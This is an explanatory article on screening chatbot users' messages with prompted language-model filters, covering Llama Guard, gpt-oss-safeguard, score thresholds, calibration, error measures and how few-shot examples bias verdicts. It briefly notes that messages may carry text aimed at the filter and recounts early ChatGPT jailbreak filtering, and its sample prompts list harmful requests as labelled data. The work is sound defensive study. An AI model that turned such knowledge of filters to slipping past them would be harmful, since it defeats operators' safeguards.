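# Language models as filters for incoming chatbot messages: zero-shot and few-shot prompting

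## How a prompted language model screens incoming messages

A company that runs a chatbot can screen users' messages with a second, usually smaller, language model. This model checks each message against a policy, which is a written description of what the company considers dangerous, and returns a label. Ordinary software then acts on the label before the chatbot receives the message. The whole arrangement is called an incoming filter, and each kind of danger named in the policy, such as self-harm or illegal weapons, is called a category.

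A message filter can use either a trained classifier or a prompted one. A trained classifier is a model whose weights were adjusted on labelled messages for this task. A prompted classifier follows instructions in its prompt and has had no training on the operator's own labels. The operator needs no dataset to start using it and can change its behaviour by editing the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the names or definitions of the categories. A few-shot prompt adds sample messages with their correct labels, and the model learns from them in context, meaning while it processes the prompt and without any change to its weights.

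### One message, start to finish

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a child process without killing its parent?" This is a harmless question about two running programs, one of which started the other, and the filter has to classify it as harmless. Before the message reaches the chatbot, the operator's software inserts it into a prompt that already contains the policy and sends the result to the filter model. The model's output is often a single word. If it is "safe", the software passes the original message to the chatbot, which replies as usual. If it is "unsafe", the software blocks the message and shows the user a refusal or a warning. Some operators send doubtful cases to a human reviewer or to a slower, more capable model.

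The software has to mark off the message as data, because the message may contain text addressed to the filter that the model could otherwise treat as part of its instructions.

*Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, contains about the shortest working example of a prompted filter. The developer sends the user's text to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and asks whether it refers to harmful, illegal or explicit activities. The reply is restricted to a data structure with one true-or-false field, so the software never has to interpret a sentence. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic asked for Y or N for the same reason. Both versions are zero-shot, and neither defines "harmful", so what counts as harmful depends on the model's training.

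A model can also fail to give a verdict. Claude Haiku 5.5 runs its own safety classifiers and may decline to answer the screening question. Anthropic advises developers to treat a refusal as a verdict that the message is harmful. Any operator needs a rule for unusable answers, because the user is still waiting for a reply.

### The proposal of December 2022

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong first proposed giving this job to a general chat model in December 2022, in the first days of ChatGPT, after users had found many ways around its safeguards. Their proposal appeared in Aligned AI's *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*. A reader pointed out under the post that ChatGPT was already sending each prompt to a separate OpenAI moderation model, but Gorman and Armstrong's filter was new because it used a chat model that followed a few paragraphs of plain English. Their prompt told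 ChatGPT to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the messages. It asked for a yes or a no followed by an explanation. If the answer was yes, the message went on to the chatbot, and if it was no, the system returned an error.

In the published trials, the evaluator rejected requests about burglary, tax fraud and drug production and allowed a question about the time of day. Its creators acknowledged that they had not tested it thoroughly. Readers quickly found that it also rejected harmless messages. It rejected all four that one reader tried, including requests for the story of Beowulf as a television theme song and for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. Another reader replaced the Yudkowsky persona with "an AI researcher" and dropped the request for an explanation. The evaluator then allowed the harmless messages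 that this reader tried and still rejected the malicious ones from the post.

These few volunteer trials used a long-superseded model and can't provide an error rate, but they show how much the prompt's wording alone can change which messages the same model blocks. The comments also contain two technical points that later filters adopted. An explanation written after the verdict cannot improve it, because the model has already answered yes or no. The software can also ignore the explanation and compare the probability the model assigned to each answer as its first word with a safety threshold.

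### What goes into the prompt

A year later, in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) built a model for the purpose by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. It is a guard model, a language model trained to judge the safety of messages or replies. This one also accepts a written policy in its prompt. When the researchers gave the same task, zero-shot, to Llama 2 without the fine-tuning, it produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

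Llama Guard's prompt has four parts. The first states the task, which is to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages in a conversation for unsafe content. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what is and is not acceptable under each. The third is the conversation, set between markers. The fourth specifies the output format: a first line that must read "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's question safe and the chatbot's answer unsafe, under criminal planning. The two checks differ only in the wording of the instruction.

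A policy in the prompt is useful only if the model judges by it, so Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to do this. For some unsafe training examples, they deleted every violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model had to learn to judge messages only by the listed categories. They also shuffled the category numbers to stop it memorising them. An operator can therefore give Llama Guard a policy it wasn't trained on. In zero-shot prompting, the operator writes the new category names into the prompt, with or without descriptions. Few-shot prompting adds two to four examples for each category, some unsafe and some safe. The safe examples are hard negatives, which are messages that look dangerous but aren't, like the question about the child process. On one moderation benchmark, the few-shot prompt outperformed the zero-shot prompt.

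In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights, in versions of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in text about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which never see the policy but infer it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it, and which must be retrained when the policy changes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models handle only text and run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. OpenAI has also published a set of teen-safety policies formatted as prompts for the model, so operators need not write every policy themselves (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

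The most detailed advice on writing such a prompt is in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with ROOST, an organisation that makes open-source safety tools. It recommends four sections:

- instructions, which state what the model must do and exactly how it must answer;
- definitions of the key terms;
- criteria, with one list of what violates the policy and another of what is safe;
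- four to six short labelled examples, chosen close to the boundary and on both sides of it.

The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds instructions for the model, and the content to classify in the user message. OpenAI advises repeating the output format near the end of the policy, avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", stating which rule applies when two conflict, and specifying how ambiguous cases are sent to manual review. The model can answer with a 0 or 1, a category code, or a verdict with a short rationale. The recommended template includes examples, so following it exactly produces a few-shot prompt.

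A short zero-shot prompt along these lines, for a policy with a single category, could read:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
You label messages that people send to a chatbot.
Judge only the text between the two message markers.
Answer with one word: safe or unsafe.

DEFINITIONS
Violence: physical harm to a person, or a threat of it.

UNSAFE
The writer wants help to hurt, threaten or frighten someone.

SAFE
The writer asks about violence in history, news, fiction
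or games, or uses violent words for something harmless.

Answer with one word: safe or unsafe.

MESSAGE BEGINS
(the user's text)
MESSAGE ENDS
```

The few-shot version keeps every line and inserts one block just before the message:

```
EXAMPLES
"What weapons did Roman legionaries carry?"
safe
"Best way to blow up fifty balloons without a pump?"
safe
"How can I hurt my neighbour and not get caught?"
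unsafe
"Write a note that scares my ex into dropping her complaint."
unsafe
```

The balloon and legionary examples are hard negatives. The zero-shot prompt already covers them in principle, under "violent words for something harmless" and "history", but the examples show the model what those phrases mean in practice. The last example does the same for "frighten", since a request for help with a letter is easy to mistake for ordinary writing work.

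### From the first token to a decision

A written verdict gives the operator only a yes or a no, so if the filter is too strict, the operator can only rewrite the prompt without knowing whether that will help. The same computation also provides finer information. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a number called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Llama Guard's output must begin with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so Inan and colleagues could use the probability of the first token as a score.

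The usual recipe sets aside the rest of the vocabulary and compares the two labels with each other. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, write it in this form, where *z* is a logit:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Suppose that for the child-process question the logit of "safe" exceeds that of "unsafe" by 2.2. The score is then 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 0.10. The software flags every message that scores at or above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, which roughly matches taking the model's written answer, the question passes. An operator worried about missing unsafe messages might lower the threshold to 0.05, and the filter would then block the question, even with the same prompt and model.

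A filter can use two thresholds to send uncertain messages to review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a small trained classifier for Bangla prompts, refuses a message if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. It sends a message to review if the score is lower but no label has a probability above 0.55, and allows everything else. Its developers chose these thresholds using labelled development data, and kept a stricter setting of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more unsafe messages. When a policy has several categories, the operator can also get a separate score for each by putting one category at a time into Llama Guard's prompt, which requires one call per category.

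A score of 0.10 does not generally mean that a message has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Weng and colleagues asked seven models that process images and text the same safety question in 15 wordings, keeping the task and labels the same. For a given input, the standard deviation of the score across wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. A typical prompt also produced overconfident scores, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. When the researchers set a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of safe inputs on one benchmark, it wrongly flagged more than 5% on a second benchmark, on average. Text-only filters may behave better, but their thresholds very likely also depend on the prompt and the kind of traffic, so an operator who edits the prompt, for instance by adding examples, should set the threshold again.

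Guard models trained for the task are overconfident too. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attribute this to training the models on a single verdict token, which rewards them for finding a few telltale phrases. When they revealed prompts to several guard models a little at a time, the probability of "unsafe" jumped at the words "credit card details". Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, had a calibration error of 0.138, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. Their own model, which scores the whole text under each label, had an error of 0.088.

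Bad calibration does little harm as long as the scores rank messages well, because the operator can move the threshold. Researchers call this ability to rank dangerous messages above safe ones discrimination. Ranking requires distinct scores, but models that reason before they answer produce few of them. The reasoning has mostly determined the verdict before the model reaches its verdict token, so the score is close to 0 or 1. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Iris Content Guard* on a benchmark of 3,195 user requests. They prompted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, with their policy. It caught 87.3% of harmful requests when they allowed it to flag up to 10% of the safe ones, but only 46.6% when they lowered the limit to 5%. Their own trained classifier, which outputs scores directly, fell only from 88.6% to 78.6%. The company that built the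 classifier also built the benchmark, so the exact margins deserve some caution. Even so, the reasoning model's large drop in detection is a problem for anyone who plans to tune such a filter by adjusting its threshold.

Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute. One reader who experimented with the 2022 evaluator asked it for a percentage and got 90% for "no" on one run and 100% for "yes" on another.

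### Counting the errors

A filter can fail by passing a dangerous message or by flagging a safe one, and several measures describe the balance between these two errors. For example, if a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages and 0.5% are dangerous, the filter screens 5,000 dangerous messages and 995,000 safe ones.

Recall is the share of dangerous messages that the filter catches. At 90% recall, it catches 4,500 of the 5,000 dangerous messages. Some papers, such as *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, report the share missed, here 10%, as the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the filter wrongly flags. At a rate of 2%, it wrongly flags 19,900 of the 995,000 safe messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous. Here it is 4,500 of 24,400, or about 18%, so more than four in five flagged messages come from users who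 have done nothing wrong.

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a filter cannot make up for dreadful precision with excellent recall. Here is the same traffic with the false positive rate at 2% and at 0.5%:

| | 2% false positive rate | 0.5% false positive rate |
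|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 500 | 500 |
| Safe messages flagged | 19,900 | 4,975 |
| Precision | about 18% | about 47% |
| F1 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Accuracy would be a useless measure here because the filter with the 2% rate labels 98.0% of messages correctly, while a filter that let every message through would score 99.5%.

Precision depends on how common dangerous messages are, and test sets usually contain far more of them than real traffic does. On a test set that is half dangerous, the filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94, compared with 18% and 0.31 in the example. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for defences against impersonation. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision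 of 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack. If attacks are ten times rarer, the defence must interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to have about the same precision.

On Meta's own test prompts, with the threshold at 0.5, Inan and colleagues report a precision of 88% and a recall of 86% for Llama Guard. About 48% of those prompts were unsafe, which implies a false positive rate of around 11%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 4% in traffic where 0.5% of messages are dangerous. Actual precision would probably be higher, because the test prompts came from a dataset collected to study harmlessness. Its safe prompts are likely to look more suspicious than ordinary questions about recipes and spreadsheets, so the filter would flag fewer of the ordinary questions. An operator can't predict from the benchmark alone how many users the filter will annoy.

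The 0.5% above is an assumption, since the true share of dangerous messages is hard to determine. For *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) used automated tools to search 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot. The tools flagged 930 as suspicious, and human checkers labelled 48 of these unsafe, or 0.23% of the original prompts. The true share could be higher, since nobody checked the prompts that the tools had passed over. The dataset that the researchers then assembled is 7.18% unsafe. They describe this rate as natural, but nearly all of the unsafe messages come from a bulletin board or from a language model that they used to write more. Chatbots also differ in their users, so each operator should calculate precision for a range of plausible rates.

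All the measures so far describe a filter at one threshold, which fixes its recall and false positive rate. This pair is the filter's operating point. To compare filters across all thresholds, researchers lower the threshold step by step and plot precision against recall at each step. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a filter that scores every dangerous message above every safe one. For a filter that scores messages at random, it is roughly the share of dangerous messages in the test set, so AUPRC values are not comparable between test sets where that share differs. Computing AUPRC also requires scores, so Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4, because they had only its written verdicts.

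Two filters can have the same AUPRC but wrongly flag safe messages at different rates. Chu and colleagues trained two versions of their Taiwanese guard model, one of them with additional unsafe examples from near the boundary. The AUPRC was almost the same, at 0.952 without these examples and 0.950 with them. In their default decisions, though, the version without them wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe messages and the other 0.9%. The test set held only about 530 safe messages, so the difference is nine mistakes against five and could well be due to chance. It still illustrates a change that AUPRC does not measure, in which the operating point shifts but the ranking stays the same. A change to the prompt can affect either the operating point or the ranking, and an experiment that reports only F1 or only AUPRC may not show which one changed.

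When a filter must also name the right categories, some evaluations measure exact-match accuracy, the share of messages with every category label correct. Even a filter that is right 95% of the time on each of ten categories would get all ten right for only about 60% of messages, if its errors were independent. OpenAI used this measure in its internal tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, which put several policies in the prompt at once.

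None of these numbers can be calculated from a running filter's decisions alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system for AI agents, points out that allow and block rates are not error rates, and that measuring errors requires messages whose correct labels are known. People can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of the flagged messages, but recall is much harder to estimate. In the example with the 2% false positive rate, the 500 missed messages are among the 975,600 that the filter passed, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of the passed messages at random would expect to find about five.

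## Why examples in the prompt can change the verdict

Adding six labelled messages to a filter's prompt changes the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". The change comes partly from what the examples teach about the policy and partly from incidental details, such as how many of the six are labelled "unsafe" and which one comes last. Researchers have studied both effects since 2021, mostly by altering examples and measuring the effect on accuracy. They worked mainly with film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences, and often with models that are now obsolete. Their results explain why a verdict can change, but they don't measure how often this happens in a deployed filter.

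### What a model takes from an example

The example "What weapons did Roman legionaries carry?", labelled "safe", shows the model the format of the task, a message followed by one word. It also shows one of the permitted labels and the kind of text to expect, which is short questions from the public. Finally, it shows part of the rule that links messages to labels, namely that questions about historical weapons are safe.

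In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the examples affect performance. They used six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and for most models the examples were still much better than none. Other changes had larger effects. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Examples that listed only texts or only labels, without pairing them, were no better overall than no examples.

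Random labels corrupt the examples only mildly, because with two labels half of them are correct by chance. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly ten points on classification. The study's standard prompts also contained no instructions, so the examples had to convey things that a filter's prompt already states, such as the permitted answers. If a filter has a well-written policy, examples probably add less by showing the format and label names, so more of their value has to come from what they show about the rule.

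### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to two ways in which a model can use examples. In task recognition, the examples point the model to a task it already knows from training, and it answers from that knowledge. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from the pairs of inputs and labels. If a model only recognises the task, it makes no difference which label belongs to which example:

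$$p(y \mid x, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_k,y_k)) = p(y \mid x, \{x_1,\dots,x_k\}, \{y_1,\dots,y_k\})$$

Here *x* is the new message, *y* its label, and each *x*ᵢ an example with the label *y*ᵢ. On the right-hand side the model has all the example messages and all the labels, but not the pairing. Researchers can therefore tell the two abilities apart by changing the labels:

| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the rule |
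|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Meaningless symbols | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy holds |
| Flipped, so that "safe" means "unsafe" | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls below chance |

Pan and colleagues tested models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets, several of them about hate speech, giving the examples either random labels or digits in place of label names. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or number of examples. With digits, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved with each addition. On a set of hateful and harmless tweets, the largest GPT-3 model went from 55% with 8 examples to 64% with 32, close to the 66% it reached with proper labels. The smallest stayed at 51% to 52%. The GPT-3 tests used only 150 messages per dataset, so differences of a few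 points mean little, but the average over all the datasets shows the same pattern.

Flipped labels are a harsher test, because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on six tasks, including hate speech. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, so its answers mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings. With flipped labels, Google's instruction-tuned PaLM models never fell below chance, whereas one without instruction tuning fell to 31%. Nearly every model an operator would prompt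 today is instruction-tuned.

Later work suggests that training can shift this balance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow flipped labels. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse learning from examples.

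Nobody would build a filter on these models now. The most useful update for small models is *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts contained an instruction naming the task and the labels, along with up to eight examples. On a hate-speech dataset, accuracy averaged over the eight models was 51% without examples, 72% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47% with eight examples whose labels were flipped.

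Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, and cites an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative because, with two labels, every prediction that is wrong by the true labels is right by the flipped ones. An accuracy of 47% therefore means the models followed the flipped labels about half the time. Results varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-7B dropped to 36%, but it scored only 41% without examples and may have just favoured one label. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 stayed at 59%. Recent small models seem to respond to the labels in their examples much more than the work of 2022 and 2023 suggests, but they don't reliably adopt the rule those labels express.

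### When the policy departs from ordinary ideas of harm

A language model can already recognize threats of violence, so in a filter for them the examples mainly have to indicate the task. A few are enough, and an occasional wrong label does little damage. But a chatbot that supports people recovering from a gambling addiction might have a policy that counts any request for betting odds as dangerous. "What are the odds for Saturday's final?" is harmless by ordinary standards, so the filter has to learn a rule that conflicts with the usual meaning of "safe".

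Judging by the label experiments, a small filter would follow such examples only partly. It would probably flag messages that closely resemble them and stay inconsistent on the rest, and a larger model would do better. The operator could replace "unsafe" with a neutral code such as "B", so the word's usual meaning no longer interferes. But the small models of 2023 were bad at learning what meaningless labels stood for, so this could easily make a small filter worse unless the written policy defines the code clearly. Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning or other methods beyond prompting for tasks whose labels have unusual meanings.

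This prediction may be too pessimistic, because flipping every label is an extreme case. The gambling policy conflicts with common sense on one topic and agrees with it on most others. A filter's prompt can also state the unusual rule in words, which these experiments did not test. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of guard models on custom policies, provides some evidence that written rules matter. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, performed significantly worse on these policies. Guard models that reasoned before answering beat those that did not by 3 to 4%. An operator with an unusual policy should write the rule out and use examples to illustrate it, since a small model may not infer the rule from examples alone.

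### How examples mislead

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews could range from 54% to 93% depending only on the order of four examples. They traced this instability to three biases, including majority-label bias, which favours the most frequent label among the examples, and recency bias, which favours the labels near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency bias had outweighed majority-label bias.

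The remaining bias favours words that were common in the training data. In a test with equal numbers of texts in 14 categories, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". A filter that has to name a category could likewise favour "violence" over a rarer term. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows on Llama 3.1 8B that models also favour some labels because of their length, regardless of the text. This problem affects spelled-out category names but not single-token labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

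Majority-label bias persists in newer models, although its strength varies. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, found the bias weaker in larger and instruction-tuned versions when they classified film reviews with four examples in the prompt. *BiasICL* (2025) used medical images to test models that read both pictures and text. When researchers raised the share of examples with a positive diagnosis but kept the total number constant, the models diagnosed the condition more often, and the increase was nearly linear.

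Examples can also strengthen a model's bias toward one answer. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o inferred students' learning styles from their chats. With examples in the prompt, it recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones, a more lopsided result than without examples. For another pair of styles, the examples reversed the bias. Learning styles are probably much harder to detect in a chat than a request for a weapon, so a filter may not be this inaccurate.

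The evidence on the order of examples has changed the most. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme case in which swapping two examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. *Order Matters* (2025) cites similar work from 2022, in which bad orderings reduced accuracy to almost random levels. But *D.Va* (2025), which presents a method for selecting examples, reports results ranging only from 68.7 to 69.3 across three orderings on the small Llama-3.2-1B. Choosing the examples carefully may have helped. Order is probably a smaller worry than it was in 2021, and an operator can easily check its effect by running the same test messages with the examples reversed.

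### Five dangerous examples and one safe one

Suppose a filter has to judge the message "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but the answer also tells a reader how to make a toxic gas. With the zero-shot prompt, the logit of "safe" exceeds that of "unsafe" by 0.62. The "unsafe" score is therefore 1/(1 + e^0.62), or 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the message passes.

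The operator then adds six examples that happened to be available from recent incidents. The first is labelled "safe", and the other five, about bombs, stalking and stolen cards, are labelled "unsafe". None of them is about cleaning products. But "unsafe" is now both the most common label and the last one in the list. Suppose the model's biases towards common and recent labels together move the gap between the logits by 1.24 towards "unsafe". The score then rises to 0.65, and the filter blocks the message.

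The numbers are invented, but they show that the verdict changes for messages near the threshold. If the logit of "safe" led by 4 for a question about pasta, the same shift would raise the question's score only from 0.02 to 0.06, and it would still pass. Some messages near the threshold are dangerous ones that the zero-shot filter missed, so recall may rise along with the false positive rate, and the operator could mistake this for a better understanding of the policy. If the shift is the same for every message, the ranking stays the same and only the operating point moves. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) added retrieved examples in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* and often saw such a shift without better discrimination in one of their two models.

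The simplest precaution is to use equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples and to mix them. Hard negatives, like those in Llama Guard's few-shot prompts, make this easier. Balancing and mixing the examples doesn't remove a bias the model already had toward one verdict.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction, contextual calibration, that needs no labelled data. The idea is to measure how the prompt scores a message with no content, and then to divide that bias out:

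1. Keep the instructions and examples as they are, and put a content-free text such as "N/A" or an empty string where the message would go.
2. Record the probability of each label and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three content-free texts.
3. For each real message, divide the probability of each label by its probability on the content-free text.
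4. Rescale the results to add up to 1, and choose the label with the highest value.

As a formula, with *p* for the probabilities on the real message and *b* for those on the content-free text, the corrected probability of a label *y* is:

$$q_y = \frac{p_y / b_y}{\sum_k p_k / b_k}$$

In the cleaning-products case, suppose the prompt with six examples gives an empty message a probability of 0.75 for "unsafe" and 0.25 for "safe". The real message had 0.65 for "unsafe" and 0.35 for "safe". Dividing the real message's probabilities by the empty message's gives 0.65/0.75 = 0.87 for "unsafe" and 0.35/0.25 = 1.40 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an "unsafe" score of 0.87/2.27 = 0.38, so the message passes again.

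With two labels, the corrected score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original score exceeds the empty message's score. The correction therefore has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the empty message's score. It can correct a badly placed threshold, but it can't improve the filter's ranking of messages. Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold for one of their film-review prompts was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy.

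On film reviews with four examples, contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9%. It added less than one percentage point for the 175-billion-parameter version, which was already at 93.6%. The gain also varied with the content-free text used. In a test with one example, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A" but only to 69.1% with "the".

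Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tried the method on guard models and measured the effect on their calibration error. Contextual calibration worked best for classifying users' prompts, where it lowered the average error over seven datasets for five of six models. When the models classified chatbot responses instead, it raised the error for seven of nine. The results for prompts, in percent, were as follows:

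| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank message | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 14.4 | 24.1 |

The improvements are small, and the blank-message column suggests why contextual calibration can backfire. The method assumes that a text without content should score 50% for each label. That is reasonable for a film review, but a blank message to a chatbot is safe, and WildGuard correctly gives it a 99.5% probability of "safe". Dividing WildGuard's scores by its scores for the blank message is equivalent to lowering its threshold for flagging a message from a 50% probability of being unsafe to 0.5%.

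The results on individual datasets fit this explanation. With contextual calibration, WildGuard's error fell almost to zero on the two of the seven datasets that contain only dangerous prompts. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe, its error rose from 33.8% to 58.7%, and Llama Guard 2's rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. Aegis Guard Defensive was the only one of the six models to lean towards "unsafe" on a blank message, and its error on that dataset fell from 30.2% to 15.6%. Since most chatbot traffic is safe, an operator whose filter correctly passes blank messages would probably do worse with contextual calibration than the averages suggest.

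Liu and colleagues did not vary the examples in the prompt, so their study doesn't show how well the method removes the bias that examples introduce. An operator could use the same idea more cautiously by scoring a blank message with the zero-shot prompt and then with the few-shot prompt, though nobody seems to have tested this on filters. A large rise in the "unsafe" score would suggest that the examples have made the filter stricter in general, and that the operator should rebalance them or use labelled messages to set a new threshold.

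## Experiments that add a fixed set of examples

The direct way to test whether examples help a filter is to run the same model on the same labelled messages with and without the examples. The policy in the prompt has to stay the same, and the measure has to separate better ranking from greater strictness, since flagging more messages can raise recall even if the ranking is no better. Two published experiments come close to meeting both conditions, and examples helped in both. Most other comparisons changed something else along with the examples or used a measure that doesn't separate ranking from strictness.

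### Better ranking

The older of the two is Meta's 2023 test of Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues ran the model on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy, which differs from the policy Llama Guard learned in training. They compared three prompts:

| Policy in the prompt | Examples | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own | None | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories | None | 0.847 |
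| OpenAI's categories with descriptions | 2 to 4 per category | 0.872 |

OpenAI's own moderation model, which had the advantage of training on similar data, scored 0.856, so the examples raised Llama Guard's score from slightly below that to slightly above.

Most or all of the 0.025 gain probably came from the examples. The table appears to show that the last prompt introduced both descriptions and examples, but the descriptions were probably not new. Inan and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that their zero-shot prompts already contained a short description of each category, and they report the same 0.847 for that set-up.

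The gain also can't come from added strictness alone, because a uniform shift in the scores leaves the AUPRC unchanged. The examples must have moved some dangerous texts above safe ones. The improvement closes only about a sixth of the gap between 0.847 and a perfect score of 1, but it is more than twice what Llama Guard gained from switching to OpenAI's categories. Inan and colleagues report only one few-shot result on this set, which doesn't show how much the score would vary with other examples or another order.

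The choice of safe examples may have contributed to the result, since all of them were hard negatives. For a self-harm category, an operator might pair a request for tips on hiding an eating disorder with a question about how to support a friend who has one. Both messages are about eating disorders, so the pair shows the model that the topic alone doesn't make a message unsafe. A prompt with only dangerous examples could suggest that it does. However, Inan and colleagues did not test a prompt with ordinary safe examples, so their result doesn't show how much the hard negatives contributed.

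*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In a side experiment, the Anthropic researchers chose prompt examples from the model's own errors. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a zero-shot classifier on labelled training data, collected the texts it misclassified, dropped any of 1,000 tokens or more, and drew examples at random from the rest. The prompt alternated harmful and harmless examples in equal numbers, which guards against majority-label bias. Every harmless example was a hard negative for this model, because the model had already flagged it by mistake.

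Sharma and colleagues then increased the number of examples and measured how many harmful texts the classifier caught at a fixed false positive rate. Fixing the rate ensures that any gain comes from better ranking. For example, if a zero-shot filter flags 2% of safe messages and the same filter with examples flags 4%, the experimenter raises the few-shot filter's threshold until it also flags only 2%, then compares recall. By this measure, adding examples generally improved the classifier. The paper plots the curve but doesn't state its values.

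Every example has to be in the prompt each time the filter reads a message, so the prompt's length grows in proportion to the number of examples. In their main experiments, Sharma and colleagues used 32 examples, which at just under 1,000 tokens each would come to almost 32,000 tokens. A thousand would need almost a million. They concluded that an operator could not keep adding examples indefinitely, and their few-shot classifier still did worse than a smaller trained one.

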